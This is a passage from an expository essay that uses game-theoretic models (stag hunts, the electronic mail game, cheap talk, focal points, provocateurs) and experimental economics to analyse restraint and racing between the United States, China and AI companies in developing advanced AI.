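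If two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 don't know even their own capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. Starting from full safety, a small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/2. It also raises the chance of disaster by ε/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway and those wins now carry a risk of ε. Cutting safety therefore gains nothing, and both teams stay fully safe.

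If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker types take risks to make up for their weakness, and a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. With a lead of 1 or more, it can afford to be fully safe. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 to stay in front, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these averages:

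| Chance of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but that means not knowing even one's own capability, and no government could stay that ignorant for long. The more practical choice is between the last two columns. Public information is worse in the first row but better in the second, where enmity is lower and cutting safety does more to decide who wins.

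In this model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for less decisive races, in which a small lead in performance improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, too, revealing capabilities can reduce risk or increase it, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them but have more reason to cut back on safety when the gap is narrow. For example, the race could calm if both states learned that China was years behind the United States, but intensify if they learned that it was weeks behind.

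### Knowing whether the rival has stopped

In both models, players can't stop or respond to a rival that stops. If they can do both, information about what a rival is doing can support restraint in a way that information about its capability does not. Two papers examine how quickly competing companies need to get that information, and their results may also apply to states.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down, pause and resume at any time, with risk growing as capabilities move ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria. The threat of a renewed race can sustain the slower pace, but only if each company sees the other's progress soon enough. If companies can hide new systems for a year, and safety research advances half as fast as a company that races,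 a company that cheats can gain half a year's lead before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, cheating becomes worthwhile and the slower equilibrium disappears. Inspections of unreleased systems would shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider companies that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each company immediately sees the other stop, the race ends by a definite point, because a company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium.

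They then add the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops, like the committed racers described earlier. Every ordinary company in this setting would rather stop at once if its rival did. When companies think the rival is likely to be the type that never stops, they all race to disaster. When they think this very unlikely, two ordinary companies almost never race for ever. In between, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, and faster detection can at first make matters worse. A company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first, so it waits for proof, and its rival may do the same. Each company stops without waiting only when detection is faster still, because it can then count on its rival to see the stop and follow before much more risk has built up.

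## Common knowledge, talk and focal points

A state can be certain that its rival would prefer a mutual pause and still have good reason to race. Suppose the United States and China have the payoffs of a stag hunt, and each will hold back only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that the other will. The United States has learned that China prefers mutual restraint, but sees an even chance that China still believes the United States is committed to racing and will therefore race in self-defence. The United States can then be no more than 50 per cent confident that China will hold back, so it races.

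Washington could tell Beijing that it wants to hold back. But it will hold back only if it thinks Beijing believed the message. Beijing can therefore expect restraint only if it believes the message and thinks Washington knows that Beijing believes it.

These doubts disappear if the two governments' intentions are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Rival governments rarely have common knowledge of anything about each other, so it matters how close to it they need to get.

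### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which getting close to common knowledge does not help. Two players need to choose the same action, but only one of them learns the fact that determines which action is better.

In an AI version, the technology is probably safe, in which case both governments do best by racing. If it is dangerous, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 0 whatever the other does, and restraining alone is worth −15, so the trust threshold is 60 per cent. Only Washington finds out whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, Washington's computer automatically sends Beijing a warning, Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each government then chooses, knowing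 only which messages have reached it.

If Beijing receives no warning, it concludes that AI is almost certainly safe and races. If Washington sends a warning and hears nothing back, either the warning got lost, which had a 1 per cent chance of happening, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99 per cent chance. Washington is therefore only 49.7 per cent confident that Beijing received the warning, so it races even though it knows about the danger.

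Next suppose Beijing has confirmed the warning but received no reply. Its confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than Washington's reply. If the confirmation got lost, Washington is still waiting for an answer to its warning and will race, so Beijing races as well. The same argument applies after every later message.

On average, about a hundred messages go out before one gets lost. By then both governments know about the danger, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still race. A more reliable connection would not help, because even if only one message in a million got lost, a government waiting for a reply would still put the chance that its last message had arrived at just under one half.

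A lower trust threshold would make restraint easier. If it were 1/9, 49.7 per cent confidence would be more than enough, so Washington could hold back once it had sent the warning, and Beijing once it had received it. As in Carlsson and van Damme's global games, small doubts rule out restraint when racing is risk-dominant.

### What the game implies for diplomacy

Like the contagion from committed racers, this result requires more steps of reasoning than real officials are likely to take. Each player must be certain that the other is perfectly rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If Washington thinks that Beijing will simply hold back once three messages have arrived, Washington can safely hold back when it receives Beijing's third confirmation.

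Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. It may also hold when players choose whether to communicate, rather than sending messages automatically. A round of bilateral visits could therefore leave doubts that a single meeting of every state would remove.

Whoever sent the last message does not know whether the other side received it. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players equally, and they can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. If a mediator sent both governments the same warning, and each copy had a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, a government that received it would be 99 per cent confident that the other had too. A joint announcement is better still, because each leader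 sees the other make it.

Governments that want to reassure each other should therefore care more about who witnesses their assurances than about how many they exchange. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) could carry warnings quickly but would not by itself make them common knowledge. Morris argues in *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge* that seemingly remote puzzles like the electronic mail game help explain how people coordinate under uncertainty.

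### Aumann's objection

Beijing may not believe a rival's promise of restraint. Baliga and Sjöström report the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1990 objection that each player in a stag hunt wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. A government that plans to show restraint wants its rival to do the same (R > S), but so does a government that plans to race (T > P). Both will promise restraint, so the rival can't tell from the promise which kind of government made it.

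Such a promise is cheap talk, meaning a message that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. Baliga and Sjöström count arms control treaties as cheap talk when no authority can enforce them. A government with stag hunt payoffs would want to keep the promise if its rival believed it, but that does not give the rival a reason to believe it.

The objection is weaker in Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, where a hare hunter gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does and so gains nothing by lying. It applies fully to an AI race, because a state that intends to win would much rather race alone than against a rival, so it has a reason to lie.

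### Why some governments would call themselves hawks

Baliga and Sjöström answer that governments also want to learn from talk what their rival will do, some more than others. They return to their game with hidden costs, in which fear of a few committed builders leads every other type of player to build too. In this version, both players announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing whether to build, and the announcements are not binding.

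In the equilibrium they construct, the toughest types, including all the committed builders, say Dove. They are going to build and want an unarmed rival. The mildest types, who have the highest costs of building, say Dove and mean it. Only a narrow band of types in the middle say Hawk. The two messages then determine what happens:

- After two Doves, mild types hold back and tough types build.
- After two Hawks, both hold back, because neither can be a committed builder.
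- After one of each, both build.

A middling type mainly worries that it will misjudge its rival, and by saying Hawk it learns exactly what the rival will do. With the earlier numbers (d = 10, m = 0.2 and costs uniform from 0 to 9), types with costs between 2.12 and 2.71 say Hawk. A type with a cost of 2.5 expects to lose 2.34 by saying Hawk, 2.36 by saying Dove and then building, and 2.52 by saying Dove and trusting other doves. These differences are small, so the incentive to say Hawk is weak.

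The messages help the mild types by removing the middling ones from the group that says Dove. Fear spreads from each type to the next most fearful, so without the middling types in that group, it cannot reach the mild ones. A mild type can then trust another player who says Dove, as long as few of those who say it are lying.

The table, calculated from Baliga and Sjöström's equations, shows what happens as m falls and committed builders become rarer. Without talk, both players would always build in every row.

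| Committed builders | Types that say Dove but build | Types that say Hawk | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 23.6% | 6.6% | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.11% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that, when committed builders are rare enough, talk can cut the chance of an arms race from 100 per cent to almost zero. In this example, they must be as rare as about one type in 90,000 for both players to hold back 98 per cent of the time. When one type in 45 is committed, both hold back only about half the time, and in a third of cases a liar arms against a rival that trusted it. Talk is still worth having, because a government with a cost of 5 would certainly lose 5 without it and expects to lose about 2.7 with it.

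The example has no equilibrium of this kind once committed builders make up more than about 10 per cent of types. The survey data discussed earlier suggest that committed racers could be far more common than that in an AI race. Such talk also fails in a prisoner's dilemma, where every type is committed.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each of these strategies. Winston Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany replied as a hawk and the race continued. In 1935 Hitler, an insincere dove, agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's but did not intend to keep the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. Ronald Reagan began as a hawk who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate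 the strategies but do not test the model, because anyone who knows what a leader went on to do can easily assign him to a type.

The model also has equilibria in which each player ignores what the other says. For talk to work, they must already share an understanding of what the words mean and how to respond to them.

### Focal points

Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can sometimes reach such an understanding without talking. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Each person can expect the other to think of it, though many other places would work just as well. Game theorists call such a solution a focal point. Which solution stands out depends on the people, the time and the place, so two governments with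 different histories may not find the same one obvious.

Two states that want to show restraint need a focal point of this kind, a line that each expects the other to respect. They can converge on a line most easily if it fits in a sentence, if even a small step over it is plainly a violation, and if both can see whether anyone has crossed it. "None" is usually easier to agree on than "a little", because once a little is acceptable, no particular amount is the obvious limit.

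| Possible line | Simple | Discrete | Publicly visible | Would limit the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt to frontier AI development | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cap on computing power | Fairly | No | Partly | Yes, for a time |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | Yes | Mostly | No | No |

A full halt comes closest to "none". In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. To apply such a pause, governments would have to decide which work counts as advanced. Nobody knows exactly where ASI begins either, and a developer might recognise the line only after crossing it, so a ban on ASI alone is less clear than it sounds. Several other calls in 2026 were merely to slow or pace development, and they named no stopping point.

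A compute cap would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train one system. Being precise would not make the cap a focal point, because 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations are all round numbers and each state will prefer the one that suits it. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap and reopening the argument over the number. A number would stand out more if an earlier agreement or a widely copied law already used it.

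A ban on AI control of nuclear launch is easy to state and understand. But rivals cannot see inside each other's command systems, and a country could comply with the ban's wording by having an officer approve whatever a computer recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

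This ban is also easy to accept. A state that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons gives up little and may well be safer, even if its rival does not do the same, so the game is close to harmony. Agreement on the ban is therefore weak evidence that the same two states could agree to stop racing.

### The Biden–Xi statement

The United States and China did agree on this line when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) sets the two governments' accounts side by side. An analysis from the Lowy Institute,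 an Australian think tank, identified the nuclear sentence as the notable development in the American readout, which otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI, but he saw a longer-term risk if two nuclear powers could agree on almost nothing about AI (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He presented the statement as a basic principle to build on.

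Such a sentence should change each side's beliefs about the other's motives only if some kinds of government would have refused to agree to it. One reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused earlier that year to sign a declaration in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches. China's agreement in Lima was therefore not automatic, although it may have objected to something else in the Seoul text. Sullivan would not say why China's position had changed.

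He also said he had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry out the agreement. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a related understanding the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

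This would cover a nuclear launch, but Bessent did not mention one. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), has Xi saying more generally that AI must always remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

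The 2024 sentence is still on the public record, but it never bound either government, and the Shenzhen understanding does not clearly renew it. "Major military actions" is a weaker focal point than nuclear launch because commanders can disagree about which actions are major. Such disagreements may soon arise often, since the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

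### Public and private words

A published statement reaches the many people besides a country's leader who affect what its government does, including generals, ministers, legislators, company heads and the next president. Each of them can also see that it has reached the others. If Biden and Xi had said the same words to each other in private, each would have known what the other had said and that the other had heard him. But an American general might know what Xi promised without knowing whether his Chinese counterpart knew it too.

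A public statement can also outlast the terms of the leaders who made it. A private understanding between Biden and Xi might have lapsed when Biden left office, but anyone can still quote the readout. Breaking a public promise may also embarrass a leader somewhat, which makes the promise slightly more than cheap talk.

The Shenzhen understanding is somewhere in between. Bessent described it on television, so officials in both countries could hear the American version. But Beijing might not describe it the same way, and the statements released after the meeting do not mention it.

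Publicity can also do harm. If two leaders announce talks on a pause and the talks collapse, everyone learns of the failure and knows that everyone else has too. Each government then has more reason to expect the other to race than if the talks had failed in secret.

### Slogans that favour racing

A slogan about racing can spread in the same way as a line of restraint, and it needs no negotiation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins" on the day that Bessent described the understanding on military AI. SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Beijing could therefore have accepted all of that understanding and still expected the race to continue.

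In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that such language reinforces itself. Xiao says it encourages policymakers to see even precautions as strategic moves, and makes cooperation politically difficult because anyone who proposes it seems to be conceding an advantage.

The slogan can affect what governments do even if none of them believes it. An American official may doubt that the AI race will have a single winner, and may suspect that Chinese officials doubt it too. But if he thinks they expect Washington to act on the slogan, he should expect them to race, which gives him a reason to race as well. A Chinese official can reason the same way about Washington. Persuading each official privately that the slogan is false would not be enough to stop them from racing, because each would also need to know that the other no longer expected him to act on it.

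Trump has also offered a different message, telling Fox News after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Officials who heard both remarks would find it easier to act on the slogan, because "moderate" does not specify where either side should stop.

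## More than two players, and outsiders who influence beliefs

An AI race has more than two players. Several American and Chinese companies build frontier systems, other developers publish models that anyone can download, and other countries host data centres. If a single racer can spoil restraint, each player has to trust all the others.

In the small model used earlier, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and losing as bad as winning is good, the trust threshold against one rival is 0.44. Now suppose there are six players, restraint benefits a player only if the other five all restrain, and each does so independently with probability r. The chance that all five restrain is r⁵, which reaches 0.44 when r is about 85 per cent. A player who thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to restrain should race, because the chance that all five will do so is only 33 per cent.

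| Others who must all restrain | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 96% |

This calculation assumes that one racing rival is as bad as five. In the small model, a player that joins a crowded race is less likely to come first, so it gains less by joining. Allowing for this lowers the figure for five others, but only to 84 per cent, because if any of them race, it is most likely to be just one.

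Small chances that a player is a committed racer add up in the same way. If each of the five has a 2.2 per cent chance of being one, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. If each has a chance above 15 per cent, restraint is worse than racing even if every player who is not a committed racer is certain to hold back.

The assumption that players decide independently makes restraint look harder than it may be. Players who see the same evidence or live under the same law will tend to choose alike. If the other five were certain to make the same choice as one another, 44 per cent confidence that they would choose restraint would be enough for a player to choose it too.

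### When a few leaders are enough

Restraint may succeed even if some players don't take part. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2008) models a hunt that can succeed without the whole group. In a group of six, a player needs 85 per cent confidence in each of the other five if all of them must show restraint, 66 per cent if any four are enough, and 47 per cent if any three are enough.

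But players whose restraint is not needed may prefer to race. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) compares two cases in which cooperation produces a benefit that everyone shares. If all players must cooperate to produce it, the game is a stag hunt, and full cooperation and no cooperation are both stable. If fewer are enough, a player's cooperation matters only when the group is exactly one cooperator short.

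Suppose that any four of six companies can keep everyone safe by holding back. One company's restraint then makes the difference only if exactly three of the other five hold back. The chance of this is never more than 35 per cent, and it drops to 7 per cent if each of the others is 90 per cent likely to hold back. A company that trusts the others to hold back therefore has a reason to race. The companies could solve this by agreeing which four should hold back, but each would rather be one of the two that race.

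This problem does not arise if the other players are too far behind to matter. If only two leaders can build ASI soon, they are in an ordinary stag hunt, and each needs only 44 per cent confidence in the other.

That may be roughly the situation among American companies racing to build the first ASI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto says he thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up.

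Followers may also slow down when leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American advances. They learn from these advances by training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copying proven methods, and buying training data once it is cheaper. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

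The evidence behind these estimates is scarce, and delaying a release does not slow development inside the company. Limits on computing power would slow it, but they would also give up part of the American lead. If American companies stopped development altogether, their rivals could still learn from the systems already released. A lead of six or seven months therefore makes the followers' restraint unnecessary only for a while. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the safeguards keep working, Chinese companies should fall further behind, but American restraint will also do less to slow them.

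Open-weight developers, who publish models for anyone to run, are closer to the case in which everyone must show restraint. Nobody can monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. One careless release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, even if its developer is far from ASI. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues similarly about larger companies that a single one abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

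The number of players who must hold back therefore depends on the danger. Restraint by a few may be enough to delay the first ASI, but preventing misuse may require restraint from every developer above some lower level of capability. With dozens of such developers, trust alone is unlikely to work.

Most third states matter more as suppliers than as racers. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so a country with no frontier project could still help another country get around a limit.

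### Firms and governments

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that competition with their peers keeps companies from slowing down and countries from imposing restraint.

At the lower level, a company that delays a model risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A company with stag hunt payoffs might well adopt such a rule, since it would want to hold back only if others did. But if every company has such a rule, one company's defection can lead all of them to loosen their standards.

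The companies may not be free to negotiate. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei has asked for a waiver so that AI companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

A government can settle this contest by law. Take the RAND prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, and let the players be two companies. A penalty of 1.5 for racing lowers T to 5.5 and P to 3.5, which turns the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of 2.5 lowers T to 4.5 and P to 2.5, and each company then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. With the larger penalty, the companies don't need to trust each other as long as they expect the government to enforce it.

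No authority can impose such a penalty on both the United States and China, but each government can make the upper level easier by reducing the number of independent players at home. Suppose three American and three Chinese companies each have a threshold of 0.44 and need all the others to show restraint. Each must be 85 per cent confident in each of the other five. If Washington can bind its three companies and has the same threshold, it needs 76 per cent confidence in each Chinese company. If Beijing can bind its companies too, each government needs only 44 per cent confidence in the other. A government's threshold may be higher than a company's, because it also fears for national security.

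Governments can cite competition with other countries as a reason not to restrain their own companies. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that the Speaker of the House rejected a moratorium, arguing that America would lose its edge over China. Critics also object to regulation for reasons unrelated to China. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that using regulation to slow frontier AI development would protect established companies from new ones. That is a real drawback of domestic regulation, but it does not show that the companies could restrain themselves without it.

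The same two levels appear in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually raced, and they often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. Blocs typically formed along national lines. Cooperation usually came only when governments intervened, through public-private partnerships or nationalisation, and deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down. The findings rest on three facilitators' recollections of people playing roles, so they show how such a race might develop but can't establish how often a real one would develop that way.

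### A third party with a public message

When restraint lasts only if every player holds back, someone who wants a race needs to frighten only one of them. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström show how an outsider can frighten two governments with words alone. They return to their game of hidden costs, where m is the gain from being the only one to build a weapon and d is the loss from being the only one without one.

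When d is larger than m, there are three kinds of government. Hawks, whose cost of building is below m, are the committed racers of earlier sections. Doves, whose costs are above d, never build. Moderates, whose costs fall between m and d, build if they think the rival probably will. In the earlier example, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 12, each government has a 9 per cent chance of building if no outsider interferes.

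Baliga and Sjöström add an "extremist" in country A. He knows how willing his own government is to build, but not how willing country B's government is. He is either a provocateur, who wants A to build, or a pacifist, who wants A to hold back. Both types want B to hold back, and everyone knows which type he is. The extremist makes a public statement, which is cheap talk, and then the two governments choose whether to build.

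A provocation makes B more likely to build, which the provocateur dislikes. He gains nothing from it if his own government, A, is a hawk that will build anyway or is so dovish that no provocation would move it. So he provokes B only when A is a moderate that would otherwise hold back but will build if B seems likely to. B understands this and concludes that A is about to build, so B builds too unless it is a dove. A learns nothing about itself from the message, but it knows that B has heard it and builds out of fear of B's response.

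This is why the message works even though everyone knows the provocateur's motive. B does not need to trust him, because B can work out when a provocation would serve his interests. The message must also be public, since A responds to its effect on B.

B is also alarmed if the provocateur says nothing, because B can then infer that A is not one of the moderate governments he would have provoked, all of which would have held back if he did not exist. A must be either very reluctant to build or fairly willing to. In the example with costs from 0 to 12, silence raises B's estimate of the chance that A will build from 9 to 58 per cent.

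The table, calculated from Baliga and Sjöström's equations with m = 0.2 and d = 10, gives the overall effect.

| Costs uniform from 0 to | Doves | Chance of a provocation | Neither builds, no provocateur | Neither builds, with a provocateur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17% | 28% | 83% | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 23% | 96% | 73% |

The provocateur does much less damage when doves are common, because B is then less likely to respond by building and A has less to fear. Both governments would be better off without him, even when A is a hawk.

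The two governments cannot easily agree to ignore him. After he provokes B, both could still do well by holding back, but each would urge the other to hold back whatever it planned to do itself. This is Aumann's objection again. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under some further conditions, holding back after a provocation stops being an option if B's leader gains more than d − m in popularity by reacting. With these numbers, d − m is 9.8, almost the whole loss from being caught without the weapon, so domestic pressure would have to be extreme. The model also has an equilibrium in which both governments ignore every message from the start, but neither can reach it alone.

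A pacifist has no such power in this game. Whatever kind of government he has, he wants both sides to hold back, so he always sends the calming message and B learns nothing from it. In a game of chicken, a hawkish extremist cannot influence anyone, but a pacifist can signal that his own government will back down, which encourages the rival to build.

A second provocateur, in country B, does not always make conflict more likely, because his messages also reveal something about B. But in the example with costs from 0 to 12, the chance that neither side builds would fall from 15 to 11 per cent if he were added.

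### Who could be the provocateur in AI policy

The provocateur in the model has to want his own government to race and the rival to hold back. A chip supplier that wanted both countries to race would not fit, because it would always send the alarming message, which would then carry no information. The provocateur also needs to know which way his government is leaning. Otherwise, he may alarm the rival without moving his own side.

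An executive of a leading AI company could meet these conditions if the company gained from a national race and had close contact with officials. So could a legislator or security official who favoured racing. In the model, all of these people would have the most reason to make a provocative claim when their government was seriously considering restraint.

State media may also play this role. In Qi's article, published in English by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in September 2026, Chinese experts describe both sides of the American debate about slowing down as attempts to contain China. An American official who read it might expect less restraint from Beijing, but could not tell whether it expressed the view of the government, the newspaper or only the experts. Baliga and Sjöström observe that provocateurs gain power when outsiders cannot distinguish their acts from those of a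 country's leaders.

People who campaign for restraint are in the pacifist's position. Chinese officials learn little about the US government's intentions from an American group that would call for a pause regardless. An AI company that calls for a slowdown against its commercial interest might be more informative. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has combined his calls with demands for tighter export controls on China, and Chinese officials can read that as a plan to keep the American lead.

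Baliga and Sjöström show that a public message can have this effect among rational players in their model. Their historical examples, such as Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 and the 2008 Mumbai attacks, illustrate the argument but do not test it. In AI policy the effect is only plausible. Hostile statements and faster development could appear together because both governments were already racing. To show that a provocateur caused the change, a historian would need records showing that one government had been inclined to hold back, that the message made its rival expect otherwise, and that the first government then raced because of the rival's reaction.

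## What experiments show about coordination and racing

We cannot predict from theory alone whether people who face two equilibria will reach the better one. Economists test this by paying volunteers to play coordination games. They change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with governments.

### Group size

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil gave groups of 14 to 16 students a stag hunt with seven choices instead of two. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student's pay rose by 20 cents for each level of the group's lowest effort and fell by 10 cents for each level of the student's own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

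Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that students' choices varied widely at first, but that 72 per cent had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. They seem to have understood the game, since 84 per cent chose the highest effort, 7, as soon as the experimenters made effort free, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. But when effort became costly again, 84 per cent fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

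Some of the same students then played in pairs with the same payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

The trust threshold helps explain the effect of group size. If the only choices were 7 and 1, a student would need to be 50 per cent confident that everyone else would choose 7. In a pair, that means being 50 per cent confident in one person, but in a group of 15 it means being about 95 per cent confident in each of the other 14. A student who keeps the same partner has another reason to choose 7, because doing so may persuade the partner to do the same in the next round.

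The governments of the United States and China resemble a lasting pair of players, while the many developers of open-weight models are more like a large group. But a state that holds back alone may not be able to catch up, whereas a student in the experiments who trusted a partner too soon lost at most 60 cents and could try again.

Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran games in which pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so one cautious player could not spoil the result. With few exceptions, groups of nine settled on their initial median within ten rounds. Early expectations may therefore matter a great deal when restraint by most players is enough.

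Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) pointed out that the conclusion about large groups rests on only seven independent observations, because students in the same group influence each other. Crawford nevertheless had little doubt that others could repeat the results, and cited similar findings.

### Talking first

In an experiment published in 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues let players in two-person stag hunts announce their intentions. Without announcements, pairs almost always ended in the worse equilibrium. They reached the better one about half the time when one player could announce, and about nine times in ten when both could. With a one-way message, the receiver learns what the sender intends, but the sender still has to guess what the receiver will do.

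In 2001, Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's objection to cheap talk, but the results were inconclusive. Testing Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that some players will call themselves hawks requires a different experiment, in which players can't see each other's costs.

### Arms races and first strikes

People sometimes attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which striking first earned a player no money but prevented the other player from striking later. Up to 80 per cent of players struck, though some pairs built up enough trust to stay at peace.

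In their own experiment, Abbink and colleagues added an arms race. Two players earned money over 12 rounds, and in each round either could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar or pay $1.50 to strike. A player with more rockets could strike safely, and the victim lost all previous earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of each other, would neither arm nor strike.

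Strikes became much more common when one player started with an extra half-rocket, so that the two could never be equal. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that unequal strength can bring peace, but their result requires the weaker side to keep some means of hurting the stronger. That condition failed in the experiment, where a lead of even half a rocket made a strike completely safe.

When the number of rockets was hidden, an attacker could no longer be sure of having more than the other player. Strikes became much rarer, although players did not buy significantly fewer rockets. This supports some secrecy about strength, but not secrecy about whether a rival has stopped racing. Trade between the players also reduced strikes, but did not necessarily reduce spending on rockets. Fear was not the only possible motive for a strike, since a player could also strike to avoid paying for rockets in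 later rounds.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state about to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack a rival's ASI project. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a similar motive in a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player a share of a pot. The declining player could accept the offer or fight for both pots, but its chance of winning a fight was lower in the second stage.

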